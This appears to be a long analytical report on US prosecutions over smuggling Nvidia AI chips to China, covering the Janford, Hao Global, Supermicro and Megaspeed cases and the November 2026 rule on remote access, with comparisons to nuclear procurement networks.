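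Much of this is still only alleged. Prosecutors can have someone arrested on a criminal complaint, a sworn summary of the evidence. They then need an indictment from a grand jury, which normally hears only their side. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers five such prosecutions with 14 defendants in total, and reports guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excludes key evidence.

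### A property company in Tampa

According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used their company in Tampa, Florida, Janford Realtor, to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal. Officers arrested both men in November 2025, along with Jing Chen, a Chinese citizen in Tampa on a student visa, and Brian Raymond, whose Alabama electronics company allegedly supplied the chips.

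Janford was a weak cover, because any seller who looked it up might have wondered why a property company wanted hundreds of processors. But the indictment alleges that Raymond, who sold to Janford, was part of the conspiracy. If he was, Janford only had to deceive officials and perhaps Raymond's own suppliers.

The group allegedly sent 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, in two exports between October 2024 and January 2025. An A100 runs at about a third of an H100's speed, so all 400 would match roughly 130 H100s and take more than six years to complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Officers stopped the next two exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other of 50 H200s.

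The announcement mentions more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China, and Ho alone faces nine counts of money laundering, so bank records evidently form a large part of the case. The announcement does not explain what first led investigators to Janford. None of the four had applied for a licence. In December 2026, EconoTimes still described Janford's role as an allegation.

### Hao Global's invented brand

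In the Texas case, the central defendants, Alan Hao Hsu of Houston and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). The Justice Department says that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Investigators seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the department's investigation, Operation Gatekeeper.

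Hsu's network also disguised the goods. Prosecutors say that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels on the chips with those of "Sandkyan", a brand that does not exist, according to Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025). Iran's carbon fibre suppliers had similarly labelled their fibre as acrylic. A false label may get past an inspector who knows that an H100 needs a licence, but it leaves the smugglers with no innocent explanation if someone opens the box.

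Officers arrested two more men that winter: Benlin Yuan, the head of an IT services company in Virginia, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York (Fang, 2025, *2 Chinese Nationals Detained Over Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia AI Chips*). Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and of an AI company in China. If the accusation is true, at least part of the demand came from a commercial firm, whereas Khan's buyers and Cheng's ultimately worked for a state programme.

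### Two Thai orders that failed

Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, allegedly spent a year trying to buy servers in the names of Thai companies. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes two orders, neither of which was delivered.

In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a computer hardware company in California. 600 of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going there, and in January 2024 he transferred more than $20 million as part payment.

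That month the seller was preparing a compliance review, and English asked it to copy Zheng and Kelly on the e-mails. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China, and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was among the recipients. In February the chip manufacturer tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale collapsed. English tried again in April, this time for 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company. He signed another end-user certificate, but that deal also failed.

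The signed certificate had been enough for the seller to accept the first order. Problems began when staff looked into who was actually writing to them. Cheng's first approach to MKS in Shanghai had failed in a similar way.

The three men ran the purchases from a group chat called "GPU Partnership", according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). When Kelly pointed out that an established dealer had a good website, company presentations and earnings reports, English replied that he had faked such things weeks before.

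According to messages in the court file, Kelly drafted a message in March 2024 to recruit partners, including companies willing to act as a "pass through partner" for customers in China. Within half an hour Zheng replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." When Kelly said he had already told other people, Zheng reassured him that it was only talk and that "no one can hold it as evidence".

Officers arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and the other two surrendered three days later. At that point the charges were in criminal complaints, and Gerut reported in May that prosecutors had until June to bring formal charges.

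### Earthmade Computer

Greg Lui owned a real computer dealer, Earthmade Computer, in City of Industry, California. Officers arrested him on 1 October 2026 on an indictment accusing him of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) summarises the charges. In 2023 and 2024, Lui and others allegedly bought restricted servers through Earthmade, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore with documents naming acceptable end users there, and then re-exported them to China. Exports to those two countries generally needed no licence at the time, so the paperwork looked valid when the goods left the United States, as EconoTimes notes of the Los Angeles shipments.

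Earthmade was a more convincing front than Janford because a computer dealer has good reason to order servers. But between January and October 2024, it received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. Shipping companies normally have little reason to pay for AI servers themselves, so a bank or an auditor might have asked who the customer was.

According to the indictment, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. One of his alleged partners later exposed the deception by telling a Malaysian official that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. At about $281,000 per eight-chip server, $300 million would have bought roughly 8,500 chips.

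An FBI official, Roman Rozhavsky, said in the announcement that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government". That would matter because the nuclear comparison depends partly on whether a state directs the trade. But Kovar describes the buyer only as China-based, and a remark in a press release is weak evidence of the buyer's identity. Lui faces up to 20 years in prison on each of two conspiracy counts and 10 on a smuggling count, and had not been convicted as of early December.

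### The Supermicro indictment

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged him, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom they call a "fixer". Officers arrested Liaw and Sun on 19 March. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* reports that a court released Liaw on bail. Chang has not appeared in court.

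The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged method. Brokers with customers in China told Liaw and Chang what those customers wanted. The two managers then had executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, order the servers from Supermicro as if for Company-1's own use. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States and shipped them to its premises in Taiwan, then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

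Supermicro had to approve Company-1's share of a scarce product, so the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly wrote false records to satisfy the compliance staff. In the Zheng case, outsiders tried to deceive a seller, but here, if the indictment is right, senior managers deceived their own colleagues and knew what those colleagues would ask for.

The nearest nuclear precedent is the fraud by sales staff at MKS Shanghai, though their false orders were worth millions of dollars, while Liaw's alleged customer spent billions. In both cases the manufacturer relied on its own salespeople to identify the buyer, and those salespeople stood to gain from the sale.

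### $2.5 billion sold, $510 million traced to China

Company-1 spent $2.5 billion on Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025, at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers, about a fifth of that total, reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. Press reports often use the larger figure, calling this a scheme to divert $2.5 billion of technology.

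The remaining $2 billion in servers could also have been diverted to China. Prosecutors describe Company-1 as a conduit and say that its servers had already left for China when auditors came to see them. But a conspiracy charge does not require the government to account for every machine, and prosecutors gave no value in their announcement for shipments outside those few weeks. Until a trial produces more evidence, $510 million is the figure to use for diversion, and $2.5 billion is the most that could have passed through this channel.

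At Lui's price of about $281,000 a server, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers, containing about 14,500 chips. If those chips were as fast as H100s and their owner ran them together, they could complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 20 days. This estimate is rough because the indictment names the B200 as well as the H100 and H200 among the controlled chips (Freifeld 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*), and B200 servers cost more but are faster.

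### The dummy servers

Supermicro audited Company-1 in August 2025, three months after the large shipments. Prosecutors say the defendants had prepared thousands of dummy servers, non-working physical copies, for the warehouse inspection. Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. EconoTimes reports that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

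Some of the same dummies were allegedly used again that winter, when the US Commerce Department arranged its own inspection. On 18 December 2025, the day before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others at a rented warehouse. They unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the dummies in Supermicro's boxes. Prosecutors say Sun posed as an assistant from Company-1's law firm during the inspection and answered questions.

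This targeted end-use visits, the one kind of check that does not depend on the buyer's word. These visits work well against a company that has only paperwork to show. They work less well when the inspector just compares a list of serial numbers with the stickers on the machines, because stickers are easy to move. While Cheng had removed serial numbers from real gauges, Sun allegedly put them on fake servers. An inspector who switched on a few of the servers would have discovered the fakes.

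The deception also created evidence that an ordinary diversion would not have left, because someone had to make, store and label thousands of replicas. The Justice Department has published photographs of the replicas and stills from the cameras. It also has the defendants' encrypted messages, which discuss quantities, delivery addresses in China and ways of deceiving the compliance team.

### Pleas and trial dates

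Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The March indictment contained only the first three. The plea agreement requires him to give prosecutors information and testimony on request. He remains in home detention in New York and is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

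Sun's guilty plea does not establish that Liaw took part or how many servers reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was to begin on 2 November 2026, according to Börse Express' *Super Micro Computer Aktie* (2026), but he is now due in court on 3 May 2027. If Sun testifies, the jury will hear from someone who worked with the brokers and prepared the dummies, though the defence will presumably point out that a cooperating witness hopes for a shorter sentence.

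Chang lives in Taiwan, where American prosecutors cannot arrest him. On 24 August 2026, Taiwan's own prosecutors in Keelung, a port near Taipei, indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The prosecutors say 74 of the servers entered China.

### One insider or many small buyers

The four smaller cases involve goods worth about $460 million, including seized chips and planned exports that never left, but excluding Zheng's failed orders. According to the Supermicro indictment, goods worth more than that moved in about three weeks. Lui would have needed two years to ship $300 million worth, an average of about $3 million a week, compared with about $170 million a week for Company-1 at its peak.

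An insider gains this speed by steering scarce stock to a chosen customer and helping that customer through the seller's checks. An outside buyer has to persuade each supplier separately, and a very large order from an unknown company invites the kind of review that stopped English. Smaller orders attract less attention but yield fewer chips. Janford's two completed exports together included enough of an older chip for about 50 servers.

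However, the large channel needs more people who know the truth. Janford's indictment names four people. At Company-1, besides the three defendants, the alleged circle included executives who placed the orders and signed the records, several brokers, and whoever prepared the dummy servers. The logistics workers who repacked the servers might not have known where they were going, just as SCOPE's staff in Malaysia did not. But anyone who builds a server that cannot compute knows it is meant to deceive someone. Each person who knew of the deception is a possible witness, and one has already agreed to cooperate.

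A large smuggling channel also leaves its evidence in one place. A single Supermicro customer had billions of dollars' worth of servers, which would have needed data centres, staff and a great deal of electricity to run. An outsider could have looked for all three without asking Company-1. A small front company leaves less evidence, since its purchases may look like a dealer's normal stock and its payments may pass through ordinary banks.

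Prosecutions are a poor sample of the trade because investigators are more likely to notice a billion-dollar customer than fifty companies like Janford. Closing one small company also does little to expose the next, since its owners may know nobody else in the business. At Lui's price, the goods in all the cases come to fewer than 28,000 chips over several years if Supermicro's share is counted as $510 million, and about 84,000 if it is counted as the full $2.5 billion. The median estimate for 2024 alone is 140,000 smuggled chips. If that estimate is roughly right, most of the trade has never been prosecuted.

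The Khan network was vulnerable both because it was large enough for intelligence agencies to find and infiltrate and because the same few middlemen handled every customer. Chip smugglers don't need to depend on one another in this way, and a Chinese buyer who loses one server supplier can go to another.

The defendants' motives also differ from those of the nuclear buyers. Apart from Rozhavsky's remark about Lui, the published accusations describe people after money. Kelly's draft promised partners "millions of dollars in profits per order", and the US attorney in Manhattan said that the Supermicro defendants had acted to increase sales. The Janford indictment mentions China's plans for military AI, but as background to the controls. Profit also motivated Slebos, Tahir and Cheng, so a middleman's profit motive doesn't rule out a state customer. But the nuclear records name Pakistan's and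 Iran's procurement agencies, and no equivalent agency has yet appeared in the chip cases.

### What Nvidia and Supermicro say

Neither company is a defendant. Supermicro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme and that it was working with investigators (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The word "current" excludes Liaw, who was a director when prosecutors charged him and has since left the board. The company began an internal investigation and disclosed that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, had sent it a second subpoena on 28 April.

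The evidence on how well Supermicro policed itself is mixed. Its compliance team asked for proof of the end user and sent auditors to look at the servers, and the alleged conspirators went to great trouble to deceive it. But the August audit accepted more than two thousand machines that prosecutors say could not run. The company had also kept selling to a customer whose purchases passed $2 billion.

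Nvidia's position changed during 2026. In May a spokesperson told Gerut that "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure", because Nvidia gives no service or support to diverted systems. The spokesperson also said that Nvidia's own checks had led to prosecutions. The Zheng case supports this claim, since the servers were to contain Nvidia chips and the chip manufacturer that tried and failed to find the Thai end user was therefore evidently Nvidia.

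The claim about support is less convincing, because Chinese customers allegedly paid for more than $500 million worth of servers in a few weeks despite the lack of a warranty. Buyers of smuggled servers do take a risk, as Iran did with Khan's parts.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee and told its chairman, Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Huang had long denied that smugglers were getting the company's best chips into China. This was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

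Huang's defence was that Nvidia obeys the export rules but cannot control what happens further down the supply chain. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) quotes him calling this chain "very complicated", since Nvidia sells its chips to the companies that assemble the computers. His description is accurate. In the Supermicro case, there were at least two companies between Nvidia and the final customer, and the first was a well-known American manufacturer.

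This is only a partial excuse, because the chip manufacturer can look past its direct customer when it has a reason to. The February 2024 check on the Thai order, for example, concerned servers that another company was selling. The senators wanted to know whether Nvidia had looked past its direct customers often enough. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, said she could not tell whether she was seeing "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". Members of both parties also questioned Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that is under investigation for diversion and denies wrongdoing.

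Scott said in his opening statement that companies and individuals were using third-country intermediaries and remote access to get round the controls. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accusing Huang of lying to the public and investors. Huang told the senators that Nvidia was strengthening its safeguards. Three days earlier, the company had announced a new compliance officer who would report to him and the board.

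Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that senators may subpoena Nvidia's directors as the inquiry continues. The committee has already authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Iran, Russia and North Korea

China is the destination in all five cases. In the Hao Global investigation, the Justice Department said the seized chips were bound for China "and other restricted locations", but did not name those locations in the parts of the announcement that Axios quoted. In the published charges, prosecutors do not accuse anyone of sending AI chips to Iran or North Korea.

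There is much more evidence about Russia, but it concerns other goods. Gerut reports that Ukraine's anti-corruption agency found 2,797 foreign components, 72 per cent of them of American origin, in Russian weapons such as the Kh-101 cruise missile. A US Senate subcommittee reported in September 2024 that American technology often reached Russia through Chinese smuggling networks.

The chips that middlemen sent to Russia were mostly cheap, common parts such as microcontrollers, which also go into cars and household appliances. Manufacturers sell nearly a trillion chips a year, of which AI processors are a small share. A trader can put a few thousand microcontrollers in a parcel, and the manufacturer has no practical way to track each one. An AI server is far bulkier, costs as much as a house and has a serial number. The Russian evidence therefore shows that the middlemen and transit routes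 exist, but not that anyone has used them to take AI servers to Russia.

Still, the absence of prosecutions is weak evidence that no such trade exists. Iran and North Korea have long bought goods through front companies, and an order of a few hundred chips would be about the size of Janford's. David Rybicki, a lawyer who specialises in export cases, told Gerut that anything connected with China is the top priority for enforcement, so officials may be looking less hard elsewhere. He added that most investigations take years, so charges over a 2026 sale to either country might not appear until near the end of the decade.

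## Megaspeed and computing rented abroad

The intermediaries in the five prosecutions had no apparent use of their own for the servers they bought. Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, has an obvious use for them because it is a cloud provider. Cloud providers keep chips in data centres and rent them to customers over a network. Investigators in the United States and Singapore are examining whether some of Megaspeed's chips went on to China, but no one has charged the company with a crime. Chinese customers could also have used chips that stayed in Malaysia, which American rules generally allowed until November 2026.

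### From 7Road to Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes 7Road as a games company with links to the Chinese state, but Senator Tom Cotton (2025), in a letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate, called it a cloud company owned by the Chinese government.

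Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. Yet its 2024 cash-flow statement shows only $844,555 going to investing activities, although the company was acquiring billions of dollars' worth of servers. It may have bought them on credit, or recorded them as inventory rather than equipment. The figure could also be in thousands of dollars.

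Bloomberg counted imports of at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 processors, between 2023 and November 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an AI research group's study of chip smuggling, quotes these figures and reports that Megaspeed seems to have bought from Nvidia itself and from a supplier called Aivres. According to Cotton's letter, which relies on a *New York Times* investigation, some of the chips passed through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under American sanctions.

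### 136,000 imported, 86,000 counted

At Megaspeed's sites, Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The difference from Bloomberg's import count is:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips, or 37 per cent of those imported

$4.6 billion ÷ 136,000 = about $33,800 per chip

50,000 × $33,800 = about $1.7 billion

That is more than three times the value of the servers that prosecutors specifically trace to China in the Supermicro case. Epoch AI assumes that four-fifths of the 50,000 were B200s and converts them to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing capacity. Together, the chips could finish a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run in less than three days.

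Some of the missing chips may have been waiting for installation rather than sent to China. Cotton's letter mentions a Malaysian data centre where American officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. Fifty thousand chips would fill 6,250 ordinary eight-chip servers, which would draw more than 60 megawatts even at the H100's power consumption, so a company could easily have a large stock sitting idle if its building or power supply was late. But chips lose value quickly as new generations appear, so this explanation becomes less convincing the longer $1.7 billion worth of them goes unused.

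The two totals may also cover different things. Nvidia's total covered equipment that Megaspeed owned, so it would leave out servers Megaspeed had sold to another company in the region. If Nvidia counted before November 2025, it would have missed later deliveries. Both totals may also rely on converting servers and racks into individual chips, which can introduce errors, though an error of 37 per cent is very unlikely.

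Epoch AI allows for these possibilities by modelling the diverted share from zero upwards. Even so, Megaspeed accounts for about two-fifths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the group's table of allegedly diverted or missing chips. No indictment supports that entry, which is based on an unexplained difference between two counts. The total therefore includes computing capacity that has not been proven to be diverted.

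Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted, according to Tom's Hardware. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after federal investigators asked for its sales records. The two are compatible, since a manufacturer can drop a customer under investigation without having found anything wrong. But if Nvidia based its assurance on the catalogue of 86,000, that assurance covered fewer than two-thirds of the imported chips.

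Megaspeed responded on 12 November 2026 that it took its obligations under American export law "extremely seriously" and had hired a US law firm to take a census of its processors and verify its compliance, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). A census could settle the matter if the lawyers match the serial numbers of working machines to import records and get proof of delivery for anything Megaspeed has sold. After the dummy servers in the Supermicro case, investigators are unlikely to accept a simple count of servers. They will probably also want to check the result themselves, since Megaspeed is paying for the census.

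### Who owns the company

If Megaspeed has a Chinese parent company, the 2023 US headquarters rule could make unlicensed chip sales to it illegal, even if all 136,000 of its chips are in Malaysia.

Megaspeed's owner on paper is Swiftdata, another Singapore company. Two Singapore citizens are the only listed officers of both companies. One of them, Tan Yong Peng, became a director of Swiftdata on 31 October 2023 and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later. At about the same time, Huang Le, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Alice Huang, ended an eight-month term as Megaspeed's managing director.

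These changes came just before the headquarters rule took effect on 17 November 2023. BIS had published the rule in October, the month Swiftdata was formed. The timing looks suspicious but proves little, because a company might have reorganised itself in those weeks either to comply with the rule or to evade it.

C4ADS (2026), the nonprofit that had earlier looked for Pakistani buyers in customs records, published an analysis of Megaspeed's ownership in September. It found a network of ultimate beneficial owners, the people who control a company or profit from it, who "may have ties" to China. Even a proven tie, such as a Chinese shareholder, would not by itself make a Singapore company Chinese under the rule, which depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

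The evidence about how Megaspeed operated may be more damaging. According to Cotton's letter, its offices in Singapore and Malaysia were nearly empty, and the few employees there rarely saw the executives, most of whom worked from China. The letter describes the chief executive as a Singaporean living in Shanghai. If investigators confirm this, prosecutors could argue that the company's real headquarters was in China, regardless of its registered address.

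### The inquiries in Washington and Singapore

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal side, and the two departments described the case publicly on 16 November 2026. They said Nvidia cut Megaspeed off in June 2025, but did not disclose how many chips it had bought by then. Cotton had written that Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia when Singapore and Malaysia began to crack down that summer, which wrongly implied that the buyer had been scared off.

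According to Evertiq, Singapore's police and customs officers began investigating in February 2025 whether Megaspeed and several other companies had made false declarations when they bought servers. The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether anyone had then sent them elsewhere. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, AsiaOne reports, so its police need a breach of local law, such as lying to a supplier. Malaysian police faced a similar limit in 2004, when they concluded that SCOPE's centrifuge parts fell outside Malaysian law.

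The police also investigated the former managing director as one of the people who controlled the company. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence that she had committed any offence. They judged that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, issued a warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. Media reports have since identified her as the woman with whom Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship. American officials reportedly suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation China rejects. Singapore says it never investigated her for espionage. None of this helps to establish where the chips are. The inquiry into the company was still open in November.

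### Renting instead of importing

A Chinese company can train a model on restricted chips without bringing them into China. It can rent computing from a data centre operator in a country such as Malaysia, send its data and programs over the internet, and download the trained model. In April 2026 Epoch AI wrote that American rules generally permitted this, provided that the operator respected restrictions on particular uses and did not serve companies on sanctions lists. The group therefore leaves rented computing out of its smuggling estimates.

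This was possible because BIS did not count computing supplied over a network as an export. A customer in Shanghai could log in to a server in Johor without any chip crossing a border.

The guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 31 May 2026 did not change this. BIS was answering exporters who had asked whether the 2023 headquarters rule was still in force. They were unsure because the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced, had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to another part of the regulations. BIS explained that the older requirement still applies. An exporter must get a licence to supply an overseas subsidiary of a Chinese company, even in a country where other buyers can import freely.

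The guidance thus covered who could buy chips but not who could use them. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to receive its own H100s, but could rent H100s from a local company with no Chinese parent. BIS also let genuine data centre operators keep using and servicing equipment they already had "until further notice", as long as they otherwise obeyed the rules.

### The November rule on remote access

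BIS restricted large rentals in the interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments. It added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang.

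The rule still applies to the supply of chips, because the supplier needs a licence when a data centre's Chinese customers will exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster points out that an operator that imports chips for local customers and later offers them to Chinese customers above the threshold may also need a licence at that point, even if it was not a party to the original sale. Centrifuge suppliers had no comparable duty to keep checking on goods they had delivered years before.

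The 90 days run out on about 17 February 2027 for operators that were already serving such customers, and those without a licence by then may "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily repossess chips in Malaysia, but this threat gives operators that want the next generation of chips a reason to comply. The rule also makes statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind that Morrison Foerster considers contestable, so an operator that believed its Chinese business was lawful could end up arguing about it in court.

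A company could do substantial work without exceeding the threshold. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 380 days. That would be too slow for a developer at the frontier, but a company adapting an existing model or serving a modest number of users could do a lot with less computing power.

BIS issued the restriction itself, so it can change or suspend it without a vote in Congress, as it did when it suspended its rule on affiliates of listed companies after less than two months. The public can comment on the restriction until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main issues for the industry.

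Operators may also look to other countries. The United Arab Emirates, where Khan's network repackaged centrifuge parts for Libya, is now a favoured destination. BIS's *News and Updates* records that in July 2026 the bureau approved the Emirati government and certain companies there to receive AI chips without a licence. The remote-access requirement applies worldwide, so it should also cover Emirati data centres with large Chinese customers, but BIS will have to find out who those customers are.

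### Chinese-owned companies in the United States

A Chinese-owned company can also acquire chips inside the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a November 2026 CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned American companies that had obtained advanced Nvidia chips. CBS found that some of them had leased or sold the chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

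The first purchase would not normally need an export licence, because the goods don't leave the country. The headquarters rule, as restated in the May guidance, covers destinations outside the United States. When the American company sends the chips to Malaysia, it becomes the exporter and has to consider the foreign customer's parent company, but before 19 November it generally needed no licence if that customer had no Chinese parent. Each step could therefore be lawful even though a Chinese-owned company had decided where the chips went.

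Whether any of these deals broke the law depends on who finally received or used the chips, which cannot be determined from the seller's Chinese ownership. The arrangement resembles Cotton's account of Megaspeed's purchases, in which the supplier also had a Chinese parent. Export controls apply mostly to the buyer, and a company already in the United States can buy chips and then resell them. Since 19 November, the sale to Malaysia has needed a licence in most cases, which at least gives officials a chance to ask who will receive or use the chips.

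### A contract in place of a cargo

A renter of chips has no cargo for customs officers to inspect, whereas Pakistan, Libya and Iran had to take physical possession of the equipment they bought. Khan could not use Slebos's steel tubes until they reached Pakistan, and Iran needed Cheng's gauges on its own pipes at Natanz. The equipment had to travel by air or sea, and most of the discoveries in the nuclear cases came from the crates or their paperwork.

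Enrichment can also be hired, and companies that run nuclear power stations routinely pay Urenco and others for it. But the customer receives uranium, a controlled material that can only be shipped under licence, and a commercial plant will not enrich it to weapons grade for a customer. Rented chips produce a computer file. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about a terabyte, and a connection of one gigabit a second would carry it to China in a little over two hours.

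The main disadvantage of renting is that someone else controls the machines. An operator can close an account in minutes, and a government can order it to do so. By contrast, nobody abroad could shut down the centrifuges at Natanz by cancelling a contract. A military laboratory would also hesitate to put secret work on a foreign company's servers, because the operator, or an intelligence agency with access to the servers, might be able to read it. A commercial developer has less to hide, and may find renting cheaper and safer than buying smuggled servers without a warranty.

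This weakens the nuclear comparison in one respect. Nuclear buyers used front companies because they had almost no lawful way to get what they needed, whereas many Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips abroad until November 2026. Some of them presumably rented chips they would otherwise have tried to smuggle. If the new rule closes off large rentals, part of that demand may return to smugglers.

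### What a cloud provider knows

The trading companies in the nuclear cases usually had no further dealings with the goods after delivery. Their files held an order, an invoice, shipping papers and perhaps an end-user statement, all of which could be false. A cloud provider, however, has a continuing relationship with its customer. To run its business, it needs to know how many chips each account has reserved and for how long, which network addresses the users connect from, how much data they move and who pays the bill each month. It can also measure its servers' electricity use.

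These records allow a calculation like the one inspectors make with centrifuges. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its rated speed performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, so a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. A customer billed for only a tenth of those chip-hours cannot have completed such a run there. A customer that reserved several thousand chips continuously for three months may have done so, but it could also have been using a model to answer questions from millions of users.

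The records are less useful for establishing who the customer really is. A front company can rent chips as easily as it can order gauges, and its users can connect through another country to hide their location. Regular payments over many months do give a bank or an investigator more evidence than a single wire transfer, though. BIS now has a strong reason to want such information, because applying the 12 million TPP threshold requires adding up the capacity that goes to Chinese-headquartered customers. But the operator holds the records, often in a country where American investigators need permission to see them. An operator that is part of a scheme can also falsify them, as Hu's group did with the accounts at MKS Shanghai.

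An honest operator also sees only its own part of a customer's activity. The rule counts linked data centres together, and Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. But a Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies. Each operator would be below the threshold and would accurately record a medium-sized customer, while the developer would have 7,000 chips.

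## How pooling by software makes chips unlike centrifuge parts

A developer can use ten sites with 700 H100s each as 7,000 chips only if they can all work on the same model. Chips that train a model together normally exchange results so often that a connection between two cities is too slow. Since 2023 researchers have greatly reduced the data that must be exchanged, and by March 2026 one group had used the public internet to train a model with 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. A buyer whose chips arrive in small lots at different addresses may therefore still be able to use them together, which is impossible with an incomplete set of centrifuge parts.

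### A minimum and a sum

A centrifuge needs every one of its parts. If a programme holds *h* pieces of a given part and each machine takes *r* of them, it has enough of that part for *h*/*r* machines. The scarcest part sets the limit, so with *k* kinds of part the number of centrifuges it can finish is

*N* = min(*h*<sub>1</sub>/*r*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sub>2</sub>, …, *h*<sub>k</sub>/*r*<sub>k</sub>), rounded down to a whole number.

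A buyer with 1,000 rotors and 10,000 sets of every other part can build only 1,000 centrifuges. The other 9,000 sets can't be used until more rotors arrive. Libya had no P2 rotors, so it could build no P2 centrifuges.

Chips that arrive in finished servers add up instead. Suppose that site *s* has *n*<sub>s</sub> chips, each rated at *v*<sub>s</sub> operations a second, and that every site runs its chips at a share *u* of their rated speed for a time *T*. The useful compute is then

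*C* = *e* × *u* × *T* × (*n*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + … + *n*<sub>m</sub>*v*<sub>m</sub>),

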